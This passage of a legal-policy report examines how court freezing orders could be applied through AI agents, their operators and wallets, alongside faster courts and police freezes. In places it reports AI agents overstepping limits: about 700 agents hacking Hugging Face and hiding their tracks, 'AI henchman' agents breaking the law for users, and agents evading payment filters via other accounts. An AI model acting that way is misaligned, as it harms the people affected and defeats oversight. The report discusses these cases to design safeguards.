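An agent-level hold would affect only assets that a court has already frozen, unlike a delay built into a payment system. The AI agent managing the assets could apply the hold, as could the company that runs the agent or keeps its wallet keys. Such holds are still a proposal and would rely on law that developed around people and companies.

### What a hold could speed up

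A hold starts only after a judge has made an order, so it can shorten only notice and the recipient's action, the last two steps of the response time. In the invented example of a £1 million theft, those steps take 5 of the 84 hours. An instant hold would cut the total to 79 hours, and the order would still freeze only £150,000.

A hold would have helped much more in the Barclays case. Software that applied the freezing orders as soon as they arrived by fax would have stopped the two payments that left afterwards.

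A hold might also cover assets that are not kept at a bank or exchange. If a company's agent has the key to a self-hosted wallet, the firm that runs the agent may be the only outsider able to stop a transfer.

Agents may also remove a safeguard that companies have now. A treasurer who knows about a freezing order risks prison by making a forbidden payment, and so may refuse a director's request to make one. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, similarly worry that AI agents in government may be more willing than human officials to carry out unlawful orders. They call an agent that breaks the law whenever this serves its user an "AI henchman", and want developers to build agents that refuse to do so. If a company has replaced its treasurer with an agent, a hold would restore this safeguard.

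### The model, the software around it and the wallet

Developers could train the AI model to refuse payments that a freezing order prohibits. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can already read legal texts and reason about them with some reliability, whereas older legal scholarship often assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into code. A model could therefore apply an order written in plain English to a payment that nobody had foreseen.

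Training does not guarantee that a model will behave as intended. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 and at times tried to cover their tracks. Agents that will do this to finish a task might also get around a rule about payments.

The operator could instead put an ordinary program between the agent and the bank. The program would check each payment against a list of frozen accounts and reject any match, whatever the agent had concluded. TRM Labs expects financial crime investigators to ask whether operators had similar controls, such as caps on the value of payments, limits on whom the agent can pay, and a way to refer risky transfers to a person.

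This kind of filter checks only the payments that pass through it, so an agent with a second bank login could pay from there. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI's rules now prohibit models from getting around restrictions by delegating a task or acting indirectly. That would help if the models reliably followed the rules.

A hold is most secure at the wallet, provided the owner cannot move the assets alone. A company that keeps the key can refuse to sign a transfer, whether an agent or a person requests it. Some wallets need two signatures, so the user could keep one key and a provider the other. The provider could then block a transfer but not take the tokens.

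### An illustration of a hold

The design below is invented, but parts of it resemble ideas in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), in which Alan Chan and colleagues propose ways to identify agents, tie them to legally responsible people and undo their actions.

1. The judge makes the order, and the court issues a machine-readable copy. It contains the respondent's details, the frozen amount, any listed accounts, the permitted spending and the return date. It also carries a digital signature, a code that only the holder of the court's secret key can produce but anyone can check.
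2. The claimant's solicitors send this copy to the agent's operator and to the respondent's banks at the same time.
3. The operator's software checks the signature, then asks the court's system whether the order is still in force.
4. The software looks for the respondent's accounts. It pauses exact matches and sends doubtful ones to a member of staff.
5. During the pause, the agent can still pay living expenses up to the weekly limit, legal fees and other spending that the order allows.
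6. A member of staff reviews the pause within four hours and tells the respondent what the operator has paused and why.
7. The respondent can ask the operator to correct a wrong match, or ask the judge to change or cancel the order.

The software pauses the assets at once, but a person decides whether the pause should continue. TRM Labs similarly argues that automation should speed up detection while people review serious decisions such as asset freezes.

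A freezing order's limit is hard to apply when a company's money is split between operators. Suppose the order freezes £1 million and the company has £1.6 million, with £900,000 under one operator's agent and £700,000 under another's. The company may spend the remaining £600,000 freely. If each operator applies the £1 million limit only to the accounts it can see, together they will freeze all £1.6 million. If each instead subtracts what the other holds from the limit, the first will freeze £300,000 and the second £100,000, which is £600,000 too little.

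The judge could give each operator its own figure, but would first need to know what the company owns and where. The respondent usually discloses this only after the order is in force, so for the first few days the operators would have to risk freezing too much.

Permitted business spending is harder to write into software than a weekly allowance. If an agent has sent spare cash to a foreign bank every night for a year, the company could argue that the next transfer is ordinary business, and the claimant could reply that the order forbids it. The agent should not decide who is right, so the order would need to mention such transfers, or the operator would have to pause them and ask.

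An operator's hold would not stay secret for long, because a user whose payment is held will ask the agent why, and developers train agents to answer honestly. Claimants therefore need to notify the banks at the same time as the operator. A public list of frozen accounts would be worse, because a debtor's agent could keep checking it and learn of an order before the banks had acted.

### Who would be in contempt

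Under fairly settled English law, a company bound by a court order cannot escape responsibility for a breach by its staff just by showing that it gave them the right instructions. In *Director General of Fair Trading v Pioneer Concrete* (1994), local managers had made agreements that a court order forbade, although their companies had told staff not to. The House of Lords held the companies in contempt.

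An outsider is in contempt only if it knowingly helps to breach the freezing order. In *Z Ltd v A-Z*, Lord Justice Eveleigh considered a bank where one employee knows of the order and another makes the payment. He thought the bank would generally be in contempt only if the first employee had authorised the payment, or knew it was likely to be made under a general authority they had given and deliberately did nothing.

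How these rules apply to AI agents is open to argument. The easiest case is a respondent who has received the order and leaves the agent running knowing that it will send money abroad at midnight, because the standard order's wording appears to cover transfers made by a program. If a court treated an agent like the managers in *Pioneer Concrete*, a company might be in contempt for its agent's transfer even if it had told the agent to stop.

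Eveleigh's test also fits an operator quite well. An operator that has notice, knows what the agent is about to do and deliberately leaves it running is at serious risk of contempt. It is much safer if it tries to stop the agent and fails, and after the Barclays decision it would probably not have to compensate the claimant for carelessness.

This gives operators little reason to build a fast hold, since they could lose a customer by pausing the wrong account and may lose nothing by acting slowly. TRM Labs suggests that missing controls could be evidence of negligence or recklessness, but it is discussing fraud and money laundering investigations. Operators may not provide holds until a regulator, or business customers who want protection from their own agents, demand them.

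A model's developer is usually less directly involved in the payment than the operator. If the developer also hosts the model, it could cut off the customer's access after receiving an order, but it is unclear whether the law would require this. The developer cannot cut off access to a model that the customer has downloaded.

Under current law, an AI agent cannot itself be in contempt, because it is not a legal person. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to treat AI agents as "legal actors", which would have duties but not necessarily rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a paper analysing the proposal, explains that it builds on ordinary agency law, which assumes that human agents must obey the law even when working for someone else.

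A duty on the agent would do little by itself, since a court cannot imprison software. That is why O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build obedience to the law into the agent's design. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that legal concepts such as intent do not apply straightforwardly to AI systems. Courts would have to decide how to apply such concepts to agents, because whether someone outside the case is in contempt depends on what they knew.

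### Notice to an agent

Suppose the claimant's solicitors email a freezing order to a company at 11 p.m. An AI agent that sorts the company's post opens the email immediately. At midnight, a second agent sends £400,000 abroad. No human reads the email until nine the next morning.

If the agent sorting the post is like a clerk, the company arguably had notice of the order an hour before the payment. If it is more like a fax machine, the order had arrived but nobody at the company knew about it. Even if the company is treated as knowing what that agent read, a different agent made the payment. The same problem arises when a bank's legal department knows something that its payment department does not.

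Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a similar question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had known that the price was a mistake, the court looked at what the person who wrote that side's program had known. This made sense because the programs followed fixed rules, but it makes less sense for an agent reading a new court order, because the people who set up the agent months earlier could not have known about the order.

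If notice of a freezing order to an AI agent always counts as notice to the company, companies have a reason to keep agents away from legal post. But a company could let agents open everything and say that no person knew of the order if such notice never counts. A court might treat an obvious arrangement of that kind as deliberate ignorance, but the claimant would have to prove it.

A reasonable compromise would be for each operator to publish an address for court orders. An order sent there would count as notice as soon as it arrived, even if only software had read it. An order sent anywhere else would count once a responsible person had read it or deliberately avoided reading it. This would give claimants a reason to use the published address.

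### What the AI companies' rules require

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, contains several rules that would help with a hold. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, stay within their authorised scope, and stop when their authorisation expires. The article mentions no duty to obey a court order.

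The draft ranks Microsoft's code first, then the operator's policies, then the user's instructions, so an operator's hold would outrank a user's instruction to pay. The ranking does not include judges, so a freezing order would have to take effect through the operator. If the respondent runs the agent, the operator and the user are the same person.

An agent that accepts shutdown does what the people controlling it want, but obeying a freezing order may require it to refuse them. The respondent could even get around a hold by switching off the agent and making the transfer by hand. Shutdown also restricts more than a claimant needs, because it would stop the agent from paying wages and lawyers.

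OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, comes closer. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) required models to obey users and developers unless an instruction fell into a specific category that called for refusal or a safer response. The update of 29 October 2026 keeps this basic ranking of instructions. thezvi reports that its highest-level rules, which users cannot override, now put more emphasis on not "violating applicable laws".

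That phrase could cover court orders, since knowingly making a payment that a court has forbidden is contempt. But a model would need to have information about the order and treat it as genuine and applicable. Otherwise, a transfer between the user's accounts looks harmless.

Under OpenAI's rules, a user's later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level, so a respondent who tells the agent on Monday to observe a freezing order could cancel that instruction on Friday, unless the model concluded that obeying the later instruction would break the law. thezvi thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly. For a freezing order, it would be safer for the operator to set the hold.

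Both documents will take time to shape how agents behave. Microsoft has not yet trained its models on the draft and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models do not fully reflect the new Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. That might help an agent recognise a real order, but it doesn't commit the agent to obeying one.

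The academic proposal for law-following AI is also less definite about private debts than its name suggests. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to core criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law. They think the case for law-following agents is strongest in government and are unsure when the law should require them elsewhere. They also leave open whether an agent may sometimes take a legal risk. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call the technology only "plausibly desirable".

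### Forged orders, wrong matches and rival courts

A freezing order in an agent's inbox looks much like an attack, because it is a message from a stranger instructing the agent to ignore its user. thezvi reports that OpenAI's Spec now lists manipulation by third parties among its main sources of risk. An agent that distrusts such messages will be harder to fool with a forged order but may also ignore a genuine one. The operator's software should therefore check the order separately and pass the result to the agent.

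A digital signature proves only that someone used the court's key. If criminals stole the key, they could freeze a business and demand money to release it. For large sums, the operator could phone the court before extending the pause beyond a few hours. A signature also stays valid after a judge cancels the order, so the illustration includes a check that the order is still in force.

Matching accounts by name alone can produce many mistakes. Suppose an operator has two million customers, including the respondent, and one in 20,000 has the respondent's name. The software will find about 100 accounts, about 99 of which belong to other people. Matching the date of birth as well would eliminate almost all of these errors. If customers' birth dates are spread over about 55 years, a stranger has about a one in 20,000 chance of having the same one as the respondent, so the operator would expect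 about 0.005 wrong matches instead of 99.

Blockchain addresses do not have this ambiguity, but an order can still list the wrong ones. The trace in Gary Jones's case led to an innocent company's wallet, and Circle's 16 freezes affected wallets that businesses used. An agent that matched those addresses correctly would have repeated the mistake. A person should therefore review an order against a business's wallet before the pause stops payments to its customers.

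Court orders can also conflict. Suppose an English order freezes a company's last £1 million, and a foreign court orders the company to pay £300,000 of it to a supplier by Friday. The company breaks the foreign order if its agent pauses the payment, and the English order if the agent pays. The operator should pass the conflict to a lawyer, who would ask the English judge for permission to pay.

The operator also has to decide which courts' orders to accept. Accepting only English orders would leave victims elsewhere without help, but if the operator accepts orders from every court, a repressive government could use them to freeze its critics' money. O'Keefe and colleagues base part of their case on the legitimacy of democratically made laws, which does not support obeying every court in the world. An operator would probably start by accepting orders from the courts that can punish it.

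### When nobody else controls the agent

A hold works only if someone other than the respondent can apply it. If the respondent runs an agent on their own computer, with their own wallet key, there is no separate operator to notify. The respondent can remove the rule, change the model or make the transfer without any AI.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring people to prove that an agent follows the law before using it in high-stakes work, and keeping henchmen off large computing systems. Those measures might work for a government department but would do little about a private debtor, because sending bitcoin from a self-hosted wallet takes almost no computing power.

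An agent may also be beyond its owner's control. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS, a set of tools for building agents, and the blockchain network Oasis. It lets developers run agents on Oasis's protected hardware. They warn that there may be no way to take down a decentralised agent. A judge could punish a respondent who set one up after receiving the order, but the punishment would not stop the agent. If the agent held stablecoins, the issuer could still freeze them.

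A company that runs an agent for an asset owner can stop the agent from signing transfers, but the owner may have a copy of the wallet key and can load it into another wallet to make the transfer there. A wallet that also needs the provider's signature prevents this. A debtor planning to escape judgment would not choose such a wallet, but a business might accept one for other reasons, such as protecting its money from theft by staff.

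### Debtors a hold could still stop

The table assumes that the operator has received a valid order before the transfer.

| Respondent | What a hold could do |
|---|---|
| Company whose agent moves cash every night | Stop the next transfer |
| Company that wants to obey, but attackers trick its agent | Stop the payment, if the software or wallet applies the hold |
| Director who tries to empty the company's accounts | Stop transfers through the agent, but not through the director's own bank login |
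| Individual whose wallet needs the provider's signature | Stop transfers from that wallet |
| Individual with a private agent and their own keys | Almost nothing |
| Anonymous thief | Almost nothing, unless the thief uses a company's agent or wallet |

Agent-level holds are therefore most useful against people who have not planned to defy the court. That group may grow as ordinary companies let agents manage their cash, because money can then leave before any employee has thought about the order. In *Vorotyntseva*, the judge announced the freezing order at about 4 p.m. If the respondent's agent had been scheduled to send the money abroad at midnight, the claimant's lawyers would have had about eight hours to reach the operator.

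## Faster courts and official emergency channels

An agent-level hold can start only after a judge has made an order. Courts can try to decide sooner and deliver their orders faster. In many countries, the police or another agency can block assets on suspicion, before anyone has prepared a civil claim.

### The hours a court can save

A court cannot act on a theft until someone notices it and has little influence over how long tracing takes, but it has more control over the later steps. The English High Court has a duty judge who hears urgent applications at night and at weekends. Standard evidence forms would reduce drafting time, and an electronic order could go straight into a bank's systems.

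In the invented £1 million theft, the freezing order took effect after 84 hours and froze £150,000. It would have had to take effect within 60 hours to freeze another £200,000. The savings in this table are also invented.

| Change | Hours saved | Response time | Amount frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty judge hears the case the same evening | 14 | 70 hours | £150,000 |
| Standard forms halve the work on evidence | 12 | 72 hours | £150,000 |
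| Electronic order blocks accounts within half an hour | 4.5 | 79.5 hours | £150,000 |
| All three | 30.5 | 53.5 hours | £350,000 |

No single change would have saved the company anything, but the duty judge and the standard forms together would have been just enough, at 58 hours. The electronic link would have mattered most in the Barclays case, where the money left in the two hours after the fax arrived, though it looks least useful here.

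A specialist court saves time partly by settling legal questions before the next urgent case. Until recently it was unclear whether the Abu Dhabi Global Market courts could grant worldwide freezing orders. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ADGM courts decide they have jurisdiction to issue worldwide freezing orders* explains that a 2025 ruling confirmed this power in a case about collecting a $149 million arbitration award. The ruling gave Binance's lawyers a recent precedent, although the case did not involve theft.

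Specialist judges cannot make up for late discovery. Dubai has a Digital Economy Court for disputes over cryptocurrencies and other new technologies, according to The Filipino Times' *Dubai court freezes $456 million in first global crypto-related asset order* (2025). That court made the October 2025 order against Aria Commodities. DIFC Courts' *Amended Order with Reasons of H.E. Justice Michael Black KC* (2025) shows that the judge had already granted injunctions on 28 February, in the same order that transferred the case to the specialist court. By then the money had allegedly been gone for more than two years.

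Claimants also lose time when they start in a court that cannot control the assets. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed in 2025 that cross-border claims over digital assets should be heard in the place where someone could effectively deal with the assets when the claim began. Mondaq's *Commercial Court Finds Good Arguable Case* warns that this place may be hard to establish. For a token held on an exchange, that place would often be the exchange's home country, whose courts can compel the exchange to act.

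### Brazil's link to the banks

Brazil's courts send freezing orders to banks through an electronic system called SISBAJUD, which replaced an older one in 2020. The judge enters the debtor's taxpayer number and an amount, and the system passes the order to the banks where the debtor has accounts. The creditor does not have to know which banks those are.

When SISBAJUD launched, it sent out each day's orders in the evening, and the banks acted on them the next business day. That is quick for a court, but an instant payment through Pix can empty an account in seconds. The judge can have the system repeat an order for up to 30 days, which catches money that arrives later. This works well against a business that keeps using its account, but not against a thief who has stopped using the account.

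The Brazilian system mostly serves creditors who already have a judgment or another enforceable document, so the judge does not have to weigh a disputed claim in a hurry. Most freezing orders would not have this advantage.

Article 854 of Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure lets a judge freeze a debtor's money without warning and sets short deadlines for correcting mistakes. If several banks each block the full amount, the judge must cancel the excess within 24 hours of their replies, and the banks have another 24 hours to release it. The debtor has five days to show that the law exempts the money from seizure or that the banks are still holding too much. A bank that blocks more than the judge specified is liable for the debtor's losses.

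The same method could help when several AI operators each control part of a company's money. Each operator could freeze up to the full limit at first, and the judge could release the excess a day later.

### The terms of the Abu Dhabi order

Binance's order of 18 November 2026 addresses a delay that a faster first hearing would not remove, because the thieves keep moving tokens after the judge rules. InfoCity's *Binance получила постановление суда ADGM для содействия возврату активов* (2026) describes separate orders for three groups.

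| Group | Type of order | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unidentified thieves | Worldwide freezing order | Not to dispose of assets, up to $6.5 billion |
| Unidentified holders of stolen assets | Proprietary injunctions and orders to hand assets over | To send the assets to Binance's side within 14 days of service, or swear that they bought them in good faith |
| 18 named companies | Proprietary orders | To keep the tokens frozen and not lend, swap or mix them |

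Altcoinlog's *Binance serves court order on hackers through Bitcoin dust* (2026) reports the 14-day rule, based on CoinDesk's reading of the court papers. CNA's *UAE court orders freeze on crypto tokens stolen from Binance wallets* describes the companies' duties, based on documents that Reuters saw.

The court does not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. Many had already frozen tokens voluntarily, and the order prevents them from lifting those freezes while the case continues. The order may also help them return the tokens. Tom Robinson of Elliptic told The Block that issuers could replace frozen stablecoins with new ones for Binance, but would first want "a clear legal basis". He thought the process could take weeks or months.

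### A list that changes after the hearing

Gibson Dunn, Binance's law firm, says that exchanges, issuers and other businesses will receive updates to a "living list" of about 26,000 wallet addresses. The orders cover categories of people, such as those who hold stolen assets, so Binance presumably does not need a new hearing each time tokens reach a new address. Someone adds the address to the list and notifies the businesses that might receive the tokens next. For each later transfer, the response time leaves out the court:

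*response time = detection + tracing + notice + recipient's action*

If tracing software spots a transfer within minutes and an exchange automatically checks deposits against the list, the freeze could also happen within minutes. But the list helps only if the tokens reach someone who can stop them, and a thief who leaves them where they are doesn't need to use an exchange. On 2 December, the 19 wallets that received bitcoin straight after the theft still held all 18,270 stolen coins, according to Altcoinlog.

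Binance's lawyers served the papers on Bitcoin addresses on 1 December, 13 days after the order. Twelve transactions, plus an earlier test, sent tiny payments to 23,444 addresses, each with a note in English, Chinese and Korean pointing to the orders. This cost about $5,800, or 25 cents an address. The theft affected wallets on 10 blockchains, according to ITWeb, so the Bitcoin payments reached only part of the trail.

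About 94 per cent of the listed addresses held no bitcoin before the notice arrived. Many seem to have been emptied already, although Gibson Dunn describes them as "holding stolen assets". Listing an old address can still help an exchange recognise where a deposit came from.

Altcoinlog argues that a business receiving coins from a listed address will struggle to deny knowing about the claim. This is a fair point about a large exchange that receives updates to the list, but it is less convincing for a small shop that has never heard of it. A foreign exchange may still wait for a court in its own country to enforce the order.

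### Innocent people on the list

Gibson Dunn's description does not specify who may add an address, what evidence they need, or how quickly they must remove one added by mistake. If Binance's investigators make these decisions, the claimant in effect decides whom other businesses should treat as holding stolen property. Coin Insider points out that an address on the list does not necessarily belong to the thieves. If just 1 per cent of the entries were errors, 260 addresses would be wrongly listed.

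Someone who bought the coins honestly can swear a statement saying so instead of handing them over. This protects buyers only if they find the notice, understand it and respond in time. For people served on 1 December, the 14 days end on about 15 December. Even users who see the tiny payment have good reason to distrust a link in it.

An order to hand over property is also harsher than a freeze, which leaves the asset with its holder until the court has heard both sides. A safer procedure would record the evidence for each address, let holders object online, and remove an address if Binance did not answer the objection within a few days. The court could review a sample of new entries without holding a hearing for each one.

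The court scheduled another hearing for 1 December to consider whether the proprietary injunction should continue and on what terms. Coin Insider says no one has independently confirmed the outcome yet.

### Freezes by police and financial intelligence units

Since April 2024, British police and some other investigators have been able to apply to a magistrates' court for a crypto wallet freezing order. They need reasonable grounds to suspect that the tokens came from crime or that someone intends to use them in crime. The court can hear the application without notice, and anyone affected can later ask it to change or cancel the order. The order covers tokens that a company with a connection to the United Kingdom holds for a customer.

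Under this procedure, a court must still approve the freeze before it takes effect. The procedure saves time because officers need only show suspicion about the tokens and do not have to prepare a civil claim against a particular thief. However, the victim depends on the police to take up the case.

Financial intelligence units, the national offices that receive banks' reports of suspicious transactions, can act before a court does. A European Union directive adopted in 2024 requires member states to let these units suspend a suspicious transaction for up to 10 working days. The units must also be able to suspend the use of an account, including a cryptocurrency account, for up to five working days, and the account holder must be able to challenge the suspension. Member states have until July 2027 to put these rules into national law, though many units already have similar powers.

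A court has up to ten working days to decide on a European Account Preservation Order for a creditor without a judgment. The debtor can spend the money during that time, whereas a suspension keeps it where it is.

### The FBI's recall process

The FBI has a process called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain for recalling fraudulent bank transfers. After a victim reports the fraud, an FBI team contacts the receiving bank and asks it to hold the money. The team does not need a freezing order first, because it relies on the banks' cooperation.

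This process consists largely of contacting the right person at the right bank. By the FBI's count, the team used it in 3,020 cases in 2024. Those cases involved about $848 million, and banks put a hold on about $562 million of it, or 66 per cent, down from 71 per cent in 2023.

Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's complaint centre in 2024, and these cases covered only about 5 per cent of that total. The process suits bank transfers that victims report quickly, which are the easiest to stop. The figures therefore do not show that a typical fraud victim has a two in three chance. A hold does not guarantee that the victim gets the money back.

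Like issuer freezes, all of these official channels depend on suspicion of a crime, so they do not help an ordinary creditor.

### A short hold with a judge at the end

The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, revised its recommendations in 2023 to ask countries to establish a power to suspend suspicious transactions. The European rules take this approach. In the United States, the stalled CLARITY Act and the Treasury's "hold law" idea would let companies make the first decision about whether to suspend a transaction.

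A hold could instead start automatically when a victim files a sworn report, and end after a few days unless a judge extended it. It would have to last long enough for a court to decide whether to extend it. In the invented theft, the company notices after 12 hours. If a rough trace takes another four hours, holds could begin at hour 16 on the bank account and the second exchange account, which together contain £350,000.

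| Length of hold | Hold ends | Court order takes effect | Amount frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | Hour 64 | Hour 84 | £150,000 |
| 72 hours | Hour 88 | Hour 84 | £350,000 |
| 48 hours, with the faster court | Hour 64 | Hour 53.5 | £350,000 |

If the court takes longer than 48 hours, the 48-hour hold achieves nothing, because the thief empties the exchange account after the hold expires and before the order arrives. Faster courts would therefore allow shorter holds, which do less harm when the theft report is wrong. If 20 of every 100 holds froze innocent people's accounts, those people would go without their money for a combined total of up to 60 days with 72-hour holds and up to 600 days with 30-day holds.

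An automatic hold would attract false reports from business rivals and angry former partners. Requiring whoever files a report to promise compensation would discourage some of them. The rules would also have to stop anyone from filing the same report every three days, since that would turn a short hold into a long freeze that no judge had approved.

### An injunction over empty accounts

*Piroozzadeh v Persons Unknown* (2023) shows that a court can freeze assets quickly and still achieve nothing. In the second half of 2021, Jahangir Piroozzadeh sent fraudsters 870,818 USDT and, by bank transfer, nearly two million Canadian dollars. He suspected a fraud by early December, and his solicitors instructed a tracing expert the following June, according to Mondaq's *High Court Sets Aside Interim Proprietary Injunction Against Cryptocurrency Exchange Binance*. The expert traced the tokens to addresses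 linked to Binance accounts. The High Court then granted a without-notice injunction requiring Binance to preserve them.

Binance had already moved the tokens into its pooled wallet. According to the judgment in *Piroozzadeh v Persons Unknown* (Fountain Court Chambers, 2024), three of the accounts were empty or almost empty. Nearly all the withdrawals had taken place some time before the injunction.

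The High Court cancelled the injunction against Binance. Mondaq's *Proprietary Injunction Against A Crypto-exchange?* lists four things that Piroozzadeh's side had failed to explain to the first judge: Binance's likely defence, why Binance might misuse the assets, why damages would not be enough, and how Binance could obey the order in practice. The court ordered Piroozzadeh to pay Binance £90,000 in costs, according to Digital Money Box's *UK High Court Rules to Set Aside Interim Proprietary Injunction Against Binance*.

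Binance could have answered at least the last point by phone. It was not accused of the fraud, so there was little reason to fear that it would warn the thieves or take the tokens. Binance's solicitors recommend getting an injunction against the account holder and notifying the exchange as a third party, as claimants usually do with banks. They have an obvious interest in keeping exchanges out of court, but the advice would also save claimants time and money.

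The court's other orders were more useful to Piroozzadeh. Binance had to disclose who held five accounts, which no one could have learned from the blockchain. Nobody alleged that these people had taken part in the fraud, so the names were a starting point for further enquiries.

### The same mistake in Hong Kong

The Hong Kong claimant who froze Binance's pooled wallet in 2022 made many of the same mistakes. The claim concerned about HK$112 million in stolen cryptocurrency, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Hong Kong Court Discharges Proprietary Injunction Against Binance Hot Wallet* (2025). The claimant left out Binance's letters about the wallet and did not tell the judge that Binance might have a defence as an innocent buyer. The claimant gave up the freezing order before the hearing, and the court cancelled the proprietary injunction and refused to grant it again. The court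 rejected the idea that claimants can disclose less because cryptocurrency disputes are novel.

Again, the claimant did get information. Davis Polk's *Hong Kong court discharges proprietary injunction against cryptocurrency* reports that the court ordered Binance to help with the tracing, provided the claimant covered Binance's costs. If the claimant had asked for this first, with notice to Binance, they might have had the answers years earlier.

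Both failures happened because the claimant left out facts that a judge could have read in a few minutes, not because the judge spent too little time on the case. A standard form for cryptocurrency cases could require the applicant to attach every reply from the exchange, say whether the tokens had entered a pool, and explain why the exchange should not be told about the application. That would speed up honest applications and make these omissions harder.

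### When nobody answers

Accurate disclosure is even more important when the respondent is unlikely to appear. Mondaq reports that in *Smithers v Persons Unknown*, the judge continued the freeze partly because the allegations were detailed, plausible and unanswered. Allegations may go unanswered because a thief has good reason to stay silent or because an innocent account holder never saw the notice. A court that decides within hours should therefore review the order once people have had a realistic chance to find out about it.

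The law also has to let people object to orders that do not name them. Kyrrex, the company that lost bitcoin because of the faulty trace in Gary Jones's case, failed to get the judgment set aside in 2025. The Court of Appeal has since set it aside, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Of Appeal Sets Aside Order For Delivery Up Of Bitcoin* (2026). The court held that Kyrrex could challenge the judgment because the order directly affected its contractual rights against Huobi, even if it did not own the bitcoin. The appeal succeeded about four years after the original judgment. The bitcoin was worth nearly £1.7 million at the rate used in that judgment and more than £5 million by October 2024.
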